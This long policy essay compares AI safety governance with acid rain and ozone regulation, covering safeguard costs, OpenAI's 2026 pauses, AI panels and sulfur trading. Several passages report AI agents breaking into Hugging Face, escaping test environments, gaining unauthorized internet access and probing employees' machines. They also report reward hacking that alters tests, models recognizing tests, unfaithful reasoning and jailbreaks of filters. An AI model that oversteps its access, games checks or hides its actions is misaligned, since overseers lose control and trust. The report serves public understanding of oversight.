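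The gain in strength is less certain than the fall in cost. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the new system and found one serious flaw in 198,000 attacks. At the older system's rate, they would have found three or four on average, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. Expert attackers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

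One developer ran these tests on its own product, and they cover only a few subjects. They don't show that a filter for fraud or hacking would wrongly block as few requests, because far more of the legitimate requests in those fields resemble harmful ones.

### Models that anyone can download

A filter works only while the model runs on the developer's computers. Some developers release their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives some protection, but a user with the weights can retrain it to comply.

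This resembles the leakage problem with CFCs, where a factory outside the treaty could supply customers that a factory inside had turned away. A filter on Claude protects the public only from what Claude can do that the best open model can't. If open models trail by seven months, which is Finke's estimate of the American lead over China, the filter delays access to each new dangerous ability by about seven months. The delay is useful if defenders can use it to prepare, for example by fixing software that a new model could attack.

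Open models also compete with closed models for customers. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) lists competition from open models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek among the reasons OpenAI cut prices in July 2026. A rule that made only closed models more expensive or more restrictive could push some users toward models with no filter.

A developer could leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. This is harder to undo than a filter, but someone who already had the material could train the released model on it.

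### Loss of control

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models in training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token and send suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. The investigators search the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of data theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

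OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. That is about 25 times the overhead of Anthropic's new filter, but the filter covers a few subjects, while OpenAI's monitors have to find almost any kind of misbehavior in a long series of actions.

A monitor also does less than a scrubber, which removes the sulfur. A monitor can only detect misbehavior, and only if it recognizes what the model is doing. It relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning is not always an accurate guide to a model's goals. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their chain of thought.

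Alignment, which means making an AI system behave as its developers intend, would be closer to removing the sulfur. Developers can test for it, but the tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests and safeguards.

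OpenAI then replayed a small set of the cases where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model had tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason.

The replay is weak evidence because OpenAI tested the safeguards on kinds of failure it already knew about. In September a research model got limited internet access in a new way, by exploiting a configuration error, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports. OpenAI has since added more barriers, but it does not claim they are impossible to breach.

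OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevent behavior that might require a pause.

Developers also admit that they can't yet prove a system safe. OpenAI wants a safety case before each major training run of its most capable models, but its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges as models become more capable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks.

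### Why nobody can draw a cost curve

Economists use an abatement cost curve to compare ways of cutting pollution. It orders the methods from cheapest to most expensive per ton removed, showing how the cost of removing another ton rises as the target gets stricter. A curve for sulfur might have started with converting a plant to western coal at $113 a ton, followed by scrubbers at $322.

A cost curve for loss of control would need each method's cost and its effect on the risk. Companies know some of the costs, but nobody knows how much risk each method removes. Suppose that a monitoring system costs $1 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and monitoring halves it, the cost is $200 million per percentage point of risk removed. If the chance is 0.1% and monitoring cuts it by a tenth, the cost is $100 billion per percentage point, or 500 times as much. Current tests can't show which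 figure is closer to the truth.

### Does safety work pay for itself?

Some work that reduces AI risk probably also makes the product better. For example, OpenAI trains its models against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without achieving what its developers wanted. A programming agent might change a test so that faulty code passes. Customers don't want that either, so fixing it makes the product both safer and better. Refusing fewer harmless requests also improves the product, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to improve its filters. Sulfur controls did much less for the companies that paid for them, since their customers got the same electricity as before.

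Companies already have a reason to do the safety work that makes money. It is harder to say who will pay for the rest, such as using a fifth more compute to monitor a model that no customer has used yet. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that customers' wishes can also conflict with safety.

Work that makes a model both safer and more useful can also speed up the AI race. If better alignment leads companies to give AI agents more freedom and release them sooner, total risk could fall by less than test results suggest, or rise.

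### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI provided the best evidence yet of what slowing down costs a company, because it stopped part of its work several times in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reported July 20 | Staff access to a model for long tasks | Failures that earlier tests had missed |
| July | Some use of frontier models in research, where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in |
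| Announced August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | To strengthen monitoring and test research systems |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model had gained internet access |
| September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |

In August OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It described the "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work but published no dollar figure.

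张 reports that OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, or about $96 million a day. At that rate, the two-week pause and the September pause would together have cost about $2.5 billion if all research and development spending during them had been wasted. The real waste was probably much smaller, because other research continued and staff used the time to improve safeguards. But the $2.5 billion is only a rough ceiling, because it leaves out any sales OpenAI lost through later releases, and its spending may have grown since the first quarter.

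American utilities spent an estimated $836 million on sulfur control in 1995, during the first phase of the sulfur program, or roughly twice that at today's prices. The upper bound on the cost of one company's pauses, which lasted less than four weeks in total, is higher than that year's spending.

The two training pauses also used up about an eighth of a seven-month lead, assuming that rivals kept working at full speed. OpenAI could lose that much time, and by mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A year-long pause would be a different decision because it would last longer than the entire lead.

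The pauses also show how loosely a voluntary promise can bind a company. OpenAI's safety policy said it would "halt further development" of any model that reached its top risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In August the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It stopped some work, continued the rest under tighter controls, and began rewriting the policy.

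### What a general slowdown would cost

Companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of US output, on American data centers and the equipment inside them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the effect of spending above its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this extra spending had raised output by only about 0.3%, mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. The effect was about 0.6% when the estimate included the rise in share prices that came with the boom.

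If the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, according to the model. Furman cautions that this is only one model.

These figures leave out AI's possible effects on productivity, which seem small so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find small effects on productivity growth. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure, adjusted for how hard businesses are working their staff and equipment, that grew just 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

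The future gains could be much larger. Furman expects US labor productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, as 冯 reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (2026). If a slowdown delayed that rise by a year, output would stay about 1% lower than otherwise until the delayed gains arrived. But Furman thinks businesses use only a small fraction of what existing models can do, so much of the gain could come even if frontier training stopped.

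| | Yearly cost | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfur control in 1995 | $0.84 billion | 0.01% |
| Data center spending back on its earlier trend | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| The same, with the AI share gains gone | $200 billion | 0.6% |
| Higher productivity growth delayed by a year | $340 billion | 1% |

On these figures, a slowdown would cost 30 to 100 times as much as sulfur control did, relative to the size of the economy. The comparison is rough, partly because the sulfur figure is what utilities spent on cleanup, while the AI figures are lost national output. Workers and money would also move to other uses, which would offset some of the loss. Furman notes that the AI boom has raised interest rates, which holds back investment in areas like housing.

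A slowdown in frontier research also needn't end the boom. Companies could use their chips to serve customers, as in Dean and Larsen's example of a company slowing down. In that case, the figures in the second and third rows of the table would be far too high. But they could be too low for a long halt, because investors may be funding data centers now in the hope of much better models.

Even if the country as a whole lost little, some investors could lose a lot. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Britain hesitated to restrict CFCs partly because of one chemical company.

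A utility that paid for a scrubber got a measured cut in emissions. The biggest difference with AI is that paying for a slowdown buys time, and the value of that time depends on whether researchers use it to make AI safer. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy one year of US output. A $200 billion slowdown would then be worth the cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points. A far smaller reduction would be enough for a disaster that killed much of humanity, but nobody can measure a reduction of either size.

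### Could regulation make safety cheaper?

Regulation might work for AI as it did for CFCs, because companies did most of their work on CFC substitutes after governments agreed to limits. OpenAI has asked for "government interventions that shift incentives" to pace frontier development, just as DuPont supported international limits on CFCs.

DuPont, however, already knew roughly which chemicals could work, and anyone could check whether a molecule contained chlorine. AI developers are in a similar position with misuse filters, which work fairly well and have a measurable cost. For loss of control, they have neither a proven method nor a reliable test. If a regulator can't tell a safe system from one that only looks safe, companies will have a reason to develop whatever satisfies the regulator most cheaply.

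The law also has to cover the dangerous activity. The EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to adopt a risk policy, according to Fortune. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, applies mainly to released models and only in some cases to those the company uses internally. But the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before release. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that agents escaped their testing environments in at least 80 incidents. The state is seeking a court order requiring safeguards, which would give OpenAI a stronger reason to look for cheaper ones.

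Researchers could test whether a rule had that effect by copying the design of Dugoua's study of CFC substitutes. They would list specific safety methods before the rule took effect, then compare the number of later papers and patents on those methods with the number on similar AI research that the rule didn't affect. A relative increase for the safety methods would show that companies were trying harder.

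Evidence of success would be outside tests showing that safeguards need less compute to provide the same level of protection. Testers might measure how much extra compute a filter needs to limit attackers to one serious flaw in 200,000 attempts. The extra compute needed for Anthropic's filters fell from 23.7% to about 1% in a year, so safeguards can become more efficient quickly. But regulation may have had little to do with that improvement, because the first version's compute needs and refusals had limited its practical use.

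To reduce the risk of losing control of AI, a method would also have to work on failures its developers had never seen, and its test results would have to predict how later, more capable models behave in real use.

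## How did scientists help governments set limits, and can AI panels do the same?

Scientists helped most with acid rain when they could tell each government how much to cut and what the cuts would achieve. For the 1994 Oslo Protocol, they mapped how much acid each part of Europe could tolerate and used a computer model to find the cheapest way to bring acid closer to that level. Two international panels now assess AI, but they have no comparable measure of how much is too much. They also depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal, and AI changes much faster than sulfur emissions did.

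### How much acid can a lake take?

The Helsinki Protocol required the same 30% cut from every member, wherever its sulfur fell. But the damage depends on where the acid lands. Soil on limestone can neutralize a lot of acid, while the same amount on thin soil over granite can kill a lake's fish.

In 1986 Nordic scientists agreed on how to define critical loads, the amounts of acid that ecosystems can take without lasting damage. Workshops in West Germany and Sweden developed the idea in March 1988, according to Umweltbundesamt (2016), the German environment agency. For a lake, a simplified version of the calculation is

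critical load = *W* + *D* − *U* − *R*

Here *W* is the amount of neutralizing minerals, such as calcium, that weathering rock releases each year. *D* is the amount that arrives in rain and dust, *U* is the amount that leaves the area in harvested trees, and *R* is the amount that must stay in the water for fish to survive.

Scientists measure these in equivalents, a unit of neutralizing power. Neutralizing the acid from 16 kilograms of sulfur takes 1,000 equivalents. Suppose that for each hectare around a lake, *W* is 250, *D* is 100, and *U* and *R* are 50 each. The critical load is then 250 equivalents, or 4 kilograms of sulfur, per hectare per year.

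Most of this is chemistry, but *R* involves a choice. Salmon tolerate less acid than perch, so a government that wants to keep its salmon must set a higher *R*, which lowers the critical load.

Countries used a shared method to calculate critical loads from their own data, and modellers filled the gaps from a European database. The most sensitive areas were mostly in northern and central Europe.

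### How the RAINS model divided up the cuts

IIASA, a research institute near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War, developed the RAINS model. It combined the critical loads, EMEP's estimates of where each country's sulfur fell, and the cost of each further cut in each country. IIASA reports that the model ran in "optimization" mode during the Oslo negotiations. Modellers entered an environmental goal, and the computer searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet it.

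Getting every part of Europe down to its critical load would have been extremely expensive, and in some places impossible. Negotiators therefore aimed to close 60% of the gap between 1990 deposition levels and the critical loads.

This example uses invented figures. The lake with a critical load of 4 kilograms receives 14 kilograms of sulfur per hectare every year. The gap is 10 kilograms, so closing 60% of it means cutting deposition by 6 kilograms. Of the 14 kilograms, 2 come from natural sources and 12 come from countries A and B.

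| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfur emitted (tonnes) | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Amount reaching the lake (kg per hectare) | 4 | 8 |
| Cost of cutting a tonne | $300 | $400 for the first 300,000, then $2,000 |
| Cost of lowering deposition by 1 kg | $75 million | $25 million, then $125 million |
| Cheapest plan | Cut 30% for $90 million | Cut 60% for $120 million |
| Equal percentages | Cut 50% for $150 million | Cut 50% for $100 million |

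Cutting a tonne of emissions costs less in country A, but a tonne emitted in country B adds four times as much sulfur to the lake. The cheapest plan starts by cutting B's first 300,000 tonnes, which lowers deposition by 4.8 kilograms. The remaining 1.2 kilograms cost less to cut in A. This plan costs $210 million, compared with $250 million if both countries cut by the same percentage.

Closing the whole gap would cost $570 million, and A would have to stop emitting sulfur altogether. Costs rose similarly in a later plan for the European Union. IIASA estimated that protecting 50% of the ecosystems that existing policy would leave unprotected would cost 5 billion ECU a year (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro), and that protecting 80% would cost 13 billion.

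With many countries and many places to protect, the problem is to choose the cuts *r* that minimize

Σᵢ Cᵢ(rᵢ)

while keeping deposition in every square *j* of the map low enough:

bⱼ + Σᵢ tᵢⱼ(Eᵢ − rᵢ) ≤ Dⱼ − g(Dⱼ − Lⱼ)

Cᵢ is what country *i* pays for its cut, Eᵢ is its emissions, and tᵢⱼ is how much each tonne it emits adds to deposition in square *j*. For that square, bⱼ is the natural sulfur, Dⱼ is the starting deposition, and Lⱼ is the critical load. The share of the gap between Dⱼ and Lⱼ to close is *g*. For the example lake, the right-hand side is 14 − 0.6 × 10 = 8.

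### Where politics changed the answer

The model couldn't determine how much of the gap governments should close, or who should pay. In the example, B has to cut by twice the percentage that A does, although A emits twice as much. If the lake is in A, B's taxpayers might ask why they are spending $120 million to protect fish in another country. Modellers for the LRTAP Convention aimed to take fairness into account, according to UNECE (2019), the UN commission that hosts the treaty. But each government still had to agree to its own ceiling.

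Some governments bargained for more time. The Oslo Protocol gave Britain until 2010 to cut its emissions by 80% from their 1980 level, with only 50% due by 2000. In the lake example, if B likewise offered a 40% cut and A kept to 30%, deposition would fall by 4.4 kilograms, closing 44% of the gap. Researchers expected the ceilings in the final treaty to protect about 81% of Europe's ecosystem area in 2000 and 90% in 2010. In the 1999 negotiations over the Gothenburg Protocol, many governments again accepted only weaker ceilings than those first proposed.

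The model was still useful, because everyone could see what a weaker offer would do to the lakes downwind. Its results were also hard to dismiss by attacking the critical loads. In its work for the European Union, IIASA found that some of the most important uncertainties in those loads made little difference to the plan for closing half the gap.

Better-designed limits did not necessarily cut more pollution, though. Aakvik and Tjøtta's 2011 study found no significant effect of the Oslo Protocol.

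### The American assessment

The United States spent ten years researching acid rain before it passed a law to control it. President Carter proposed a research program in August 1979, and Congress created it in June 1980 as the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), according to the National Academies. NAPAP employed hundreds of scientists and produced 27 volumes on the state of the science.

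The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) cost $500 million, and Reason's *No Pap* (1990) pointed out that the program's conclusions had something to upset everyone. NAPAP found that sulfur and nitrogen pollution had caused most of the acidification in eastern lakes and streams, which industry had disputed. But only 4% of the lakes in the sample were acidic, and it found no evidence that acid rain harmed crops.

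The 4% figure was easy to misread. It was an average, so it did not show how badly places like the Adirondack Mountains in New York were affected, and it left out lakes that were still losing their ability to neutralize acid. It also did not measure effects on human health, which accounted for almost all of the law's benefits. NAPAP's later *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress* lists damage to public health among the effects that research had clearly demonstrated.

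People disagree about how much the program influenced the 1990 law. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* calls the law part of the program's legacy. But President George H. W. Bush had proposed a ten-million-ton cut in 1989, so that number can't have come from the final assessment. The program's earlier results may have helped, as did research by others, such as the ecologist Gene Likens, who had been measuring rain and streams in New Hampshire since 1963.

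Likens and other scientists briefed President Reagan in 1983, but for most of the decade the administration wanted more research before new controls. In CBS News' *What happened to acid rain?*, Likens says he was "very surprised" when Congress acted, and that "it took 27 years in order for us to take specific action." A long research program can inform a decision, but politicians can also use it as an excuse to delay one.

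### Three panels for ozone

The Montreal Protocol made scientific advice part of the treaty. From 1990, its members had to review their limits at least every four years, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They divided the work among separate panels:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer and the chemicals that damage it.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems.
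- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies which substitutes work and what they cost.

Separating these questions kept disputes about the price of refrigerators from becoming disputes about chemistry. The technology panel also drew on engineers from companies that used CFCs, who knew whether a substitute could clean a circuit board, though some of their employers had money at stake.

The first assessments, in 1989, showed that the 50% cut agreed in 1987 was too weak. CFCs last for decades, so they can keep building up even after emissions fall. Suppose, in round numbers, that natural processes destroy 100,000 tonnes a year and the world emits 400,000. If emissions were halved to 200,000, the atmosphere would still gain 100,000 tonnes every year. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000.

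### Why governments used some assessments more than others

The RAINS modellers and the ozone panels answered questions governments had to decide. NAPAP mostly explained what acid rain had done and gave its final answers after the president had chosen a target.

It also helped that the countries that had to act took part in the research, because a government could less easily dismiss results as another country's propaganda when its own experts had supplied the data. Britain stayed out of the Helsinki Protocol, but it belonged to the LRTAP Convention and EMEP, so it helped measure the problem before it accepted a limit. According to UNECE, work on RAINS increasingly brought together scientists from East and West.

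Too much government involvement can make an assessment slow or less credible. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how governments review the UN climate panel's drafts and approve its summaries. Each cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. But governments may ignore the findings if they have no role in the assessment. Climate change also shows that a respected assessment can't make up for weak incentives to act.

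### Two panels for AI

The older of the two AI projects is the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was an interim version, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The second and latest edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026.

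The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
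|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Authors | More than 30 writers, with over 100 experts involved | 40 members serving in a personal capacity until 2029 |
| Governments' role | Over 30 countries and organizations nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints members but doesn't approve findings |
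| United States | Not on the list of nominating countries | Two members, but the government voted against their appointment |
| China | On the list | Two members, and the government voted in favor |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The vote on the UN panel's members was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The lack of American support matters because the United States has an estimated 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). China has another 15%. American scientists and companies contribute to both projects, but that doesn't commit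 their government to accepting the results.

Both panels found that safety testing is falling behind. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

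In its July report, the UN Scientific Panel on AI found that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Neither this panel nor the one behind the AI Safety Report can order a company to hand over more. The AI Safety Report has reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but their comments on a draft don't open the companies' records to inspection. Norway could measure British sulfur in its own rain, but an AI panel can't observe an unreleased model from outside.

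The UN Scientific Panel on AI's most specific work so far is a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. The panel plans its next annual report for a conference in New York in May 2027.

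When the July report came out, UN secretary-general António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). Ressa was less sure they would listen, asking, "will its Member States move?" (UN News, 2026).

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. That could make it harder to say who has to act. An acid rain assessment that described sulfur without mentioning power stations would have had the same problem.

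Others question the UN AI panel's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't show that the panel's findings are wrong. The ozone treaty's technology panel also needed people from industry, but anyone could test the substitutes they recommended. Outsiders can't check a company's private AI tests in the same way, so the AI panel's members need to be more open about their interests.

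### AI has no critical load

Scientists could relate kilograms of sulfur per hectare to the loss of fish, but no measure of AI reliably predicts how much damage a system will do. Negotiators therefore can't ask an AI panel for the cheapest way to close 60% of the gap between current risk and a safe level, because nobody can say how large that gap is.

The closest equivalents to critical loads in AI are the risk levels at which companies promise to add safeguards or stop. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. But the UN Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers set these levels themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. European countries also worked out their own critical loads, but they used a shared method, so negotiators could compare a Swedish figure with a Polish one.

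An AI panel could begin by developing a shared method for measuring one kind of misuse. Suppose that 5% of untrained volunteers can complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure, and that 15% can do it with a particular model's help. Governments could agree on the largest increase they would accept, much as they chose 60% for the Oslo Protocol. The test would not predict how many people would try to make a weapon. A shared method would be difficult to develop for loss of control, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

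Neither panel makes policy recommendations, but they could still help set limits. The RAINS modellers calculated what different goals for Europe would cost without choosing the goal themselves. An AI panel could similarly compare what different limits would cover and miss.

### Damage that people can see

Visible damage, such as forest decline in West Germany, helped turn scientific findings into political decisions. In 1985 the ozone hole gave the public a clear picture of a previously obscure chemical theory.

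The public's fears had this effect even though they were partly inaccurate. German forests never died on the scale many people expected in the early 1980s. In the United States, fine particles did most of the harm but attracted much less attention than dying trees and lakes without fish.

Acid rain also did its damage gradually. The most sensitive lakes lost their fish first, so governments had warning while other lakes were still healthy. Small AI incidents might provide a similar warning. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, prompted the UN panel's brief, California's lawsuit and closer monitoring at OpenAI.

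Small failures can warn people about large ones only if they come first and look similar. The UN Scientific Panel on AI is concerned that current training methods can lead agents to hide what they are doing. If a more capable agent did this well, people might see fewer incidents even as the danger increased.

### How long can governments wait?

Svante Odén warned about acid rain in 1967. The first sulfur limits came 18 years later, in the Helsinki Protocol, and limits based on critical loads came 27 years after his warning. Acid rain damaged soils and lakes in the meantime, but the research didn't go out of date quickly. A large coal plant emitted about as much sulfur in 1985 as it had in 1980, unless its owner changed the fuel or fitted a scrubber.

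AI research goes out of date much faster than acid rain research. In November 2026, METR found that AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, were doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, they will grow about tenfold in a year.

| Process | Time | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| From the Hugging Face break-in to the UN panel's brief | 2 months | 1.5-fold |
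| From the UN panel's first report to its next | 10 months | 7-fold |
| Between the ozone panels' full assessments | 4 years | 10,000-fold |
| One cycle of the UN climate panel | 6 years | 1,000,000-fold |

The last two rows extrapolate the current trend and aren't forecasts. Ten thousand times the current 27 hours would be about 135 years of full-time work, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Time horizons also measure what models can do, not how dangerous they are. Still, a panel that reported every four years would describe systems that had long since been replaced.

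AI is advancing so fast that even annual reports can quickly fall out of date. In July, the UN Scientific Panel on AI cited a study in which AI time horizons doubled every four to seven months. A government that planned on seven months would expect about 3.3-fold growth in a year, but METR's latest figure implies tenfold growth.

The UN panel can respond faster with short briefs, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that these get less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports. A brief is useful for explaining an incident, but governments would probably want a more careful review before agreeing to a costly limit.

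### Ozone limits came before the proof

Governments acted on ozone before the science was settled. Two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, six months before scientists established that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments relied on later reviews to judge whether the first cut in CFCs was enough.

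This is a good argument against demanding proof of an AI catastrophe before setting any limits, because by then it would be too late to prevent the worst harm. But in 1987 governments knew which chemicals to restrict and could count how much of them companies made, even though scientists were still unsure how much damage CFCs were doing. With AI, governments are unsure both how much harm to expect and what to restrict. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

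An early limit on AI would therefore have to be easy to change. Governments could start by limiting compute and ask a panel to check every few months how much capability the limit still allowed. The panel would need recent test results from inside the companies, and the US and Chinese governments would have to agree in advance to take its findings seriously.

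## How did sulfur trading work, and why did the market collapse?

Sulfur trading let power plants that could cut pollution cheaply make more of the cuts, while other plants paid them for it by buying their spare allowances. The market worked well for about ten years. But Congress had written the cap into law, so EPA could not lower it when evidence grew that sulfur pollution was killing people. EPA tried to tighten the limit another way, but a court ruled against it. After the state limits that followed, almost no plants needed to buy allowances.

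### Two plants under one cap

Suppose two power plants each emit 40,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year, and the government wants to halve the total. The cost of cutting one more ton starts near zero at both plants and rises with every 1,000 tons already cut, by $10 at plant A and $30 at plant B.

If each plant has to cut 20,000 tons, the last ton costs $200 at A and $600 at B. The average ton costs half as much as the last one, so A spends $2 million and B spends $6 million.

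Now suppose the government gives each plant 20,000 allowances and lets them trade. B would pay up to $600 to avoid cutting its last ton, and A could cut an extra ton for just over $200, so both gain from a deal. They keep trading until another ton costs the same at both plants. If A cuts *a* thousand tons and B cuts *b* thousand, then

10*a* = 30*b* and *a* + *b* = 40

so A cuts 30,000 tons and B cuts 10,000. The last ton costs $300 at each plant, which is also the price of an allowance.

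| | Equal cuts | With trading |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A cuts | 20,000 tons for $2 million | 30,000 tons for $4.5 million |
| Plant B cuts | 20,000 tons for $6 million | 10,000 tons for $1.5 million |
| B pays A for 10,000 allowances | – | $3 million |
| A's cost after the payment | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| B's cost after the payment | $6 million | $4.5 million |
| Total cost | $8 million | $6 million |

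Trading cuts the same amount of pollution for 25% less, and the government doesn't need to know what either plant's costs are.

A tax of $300 a ton would produce the same cuts, but the government would have to guess the right rate. At $200 a ton, the plants would cut only about 27,000 tons between them. A cap makes the amount of pollution certain and the price uncertain, while a tax does the reverse. Taxes are also much less popular because they make the cost of cutting pollution so visible, according to *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012).

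### The rules of the American program

The program's first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 dirtiest coal-fired units (261 by the Energy Information Administration's count) at 110 power plants. In 2000 the program expanded to about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuel plants in the contiguous United States. The permanent cap of 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants emitted in 1980, took full effect in 2010, according to EPA (2023).

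Utilities got most of their allowances free. The number depended largely on a standard emission rate and how much fuel each plant had burned in 1985–1987. At the usual first-phase rate of 2.5 pounds per million Btu, a plant that had burned 60 trillion Btu of coal a year would get 75,000 allowances. The utility could use them, sell them or bank them for later years.

Many companies cut more than they had to in the first phase and banked the spare allowances. Emissions fell well below the first-phase target, then exceeded the annual cap in the early 2000s as companies used the banked allowances. Banking made some of the cuts happen earlier, which helped people's lungs sooner, and it steadied allowance prices.

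A plant without enough allowances had to pay a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton and surrender extra allowances. The law set the fine and made it automatic, so companies could not negotiate it. Allowances cost $200 or less until 2003, so the fine alone was at least ten times the price of an allowance.

Congress worried that established utilities might hoard allowances to keep out new competitors, so it had EPA hold back 2.8% of allowances for a yearly auction open to anyone. EPA returned the proceeds to the utilities. The law also let companies buy allowances directly from the government for $1,500 each, but EPA dropped that option in 1997 because nobody needed it. By March 1998, unrelated companies had traded 20.3 million allowances, compared with 1.3 million sold in the auctions.

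### How free allowances won votes

Giving one plant more allowances does not change how much pollution is worth cutting at each plant. If the government gave all 40,000 allowances in the example to plant B, A would have to buy 10,000. The price would still be $300, and A would still cut 30,000 tons and B 10,000. But A would now pay $7.5 million in total, while B would make a profit of $1.5 million.

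Congress could therefore use allowances to win support without allowing more pollution. Members fought to get more of them for utilities in their districts. Midwestern power companies that burned high-sulfur coal were expected to lose the most, and VoxEU reports that researchers consider the free allowances given to these companies essential to passing the law. Senators from states that mined high-sulfur coal also won bonus allowances for plants that installed scrubbers, because those plants could keep burning that coal. The law passed the Senate 89 to 11 and the House 401 to 21.

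Selling the allowances would have been much harder politically. In the example, the government would collect $12 million for 40,000 allowances, twice what the plants spend on cutting pollution. It could have used such revenue to lower other taxes, but hardly anyone in 1990 argued for that.

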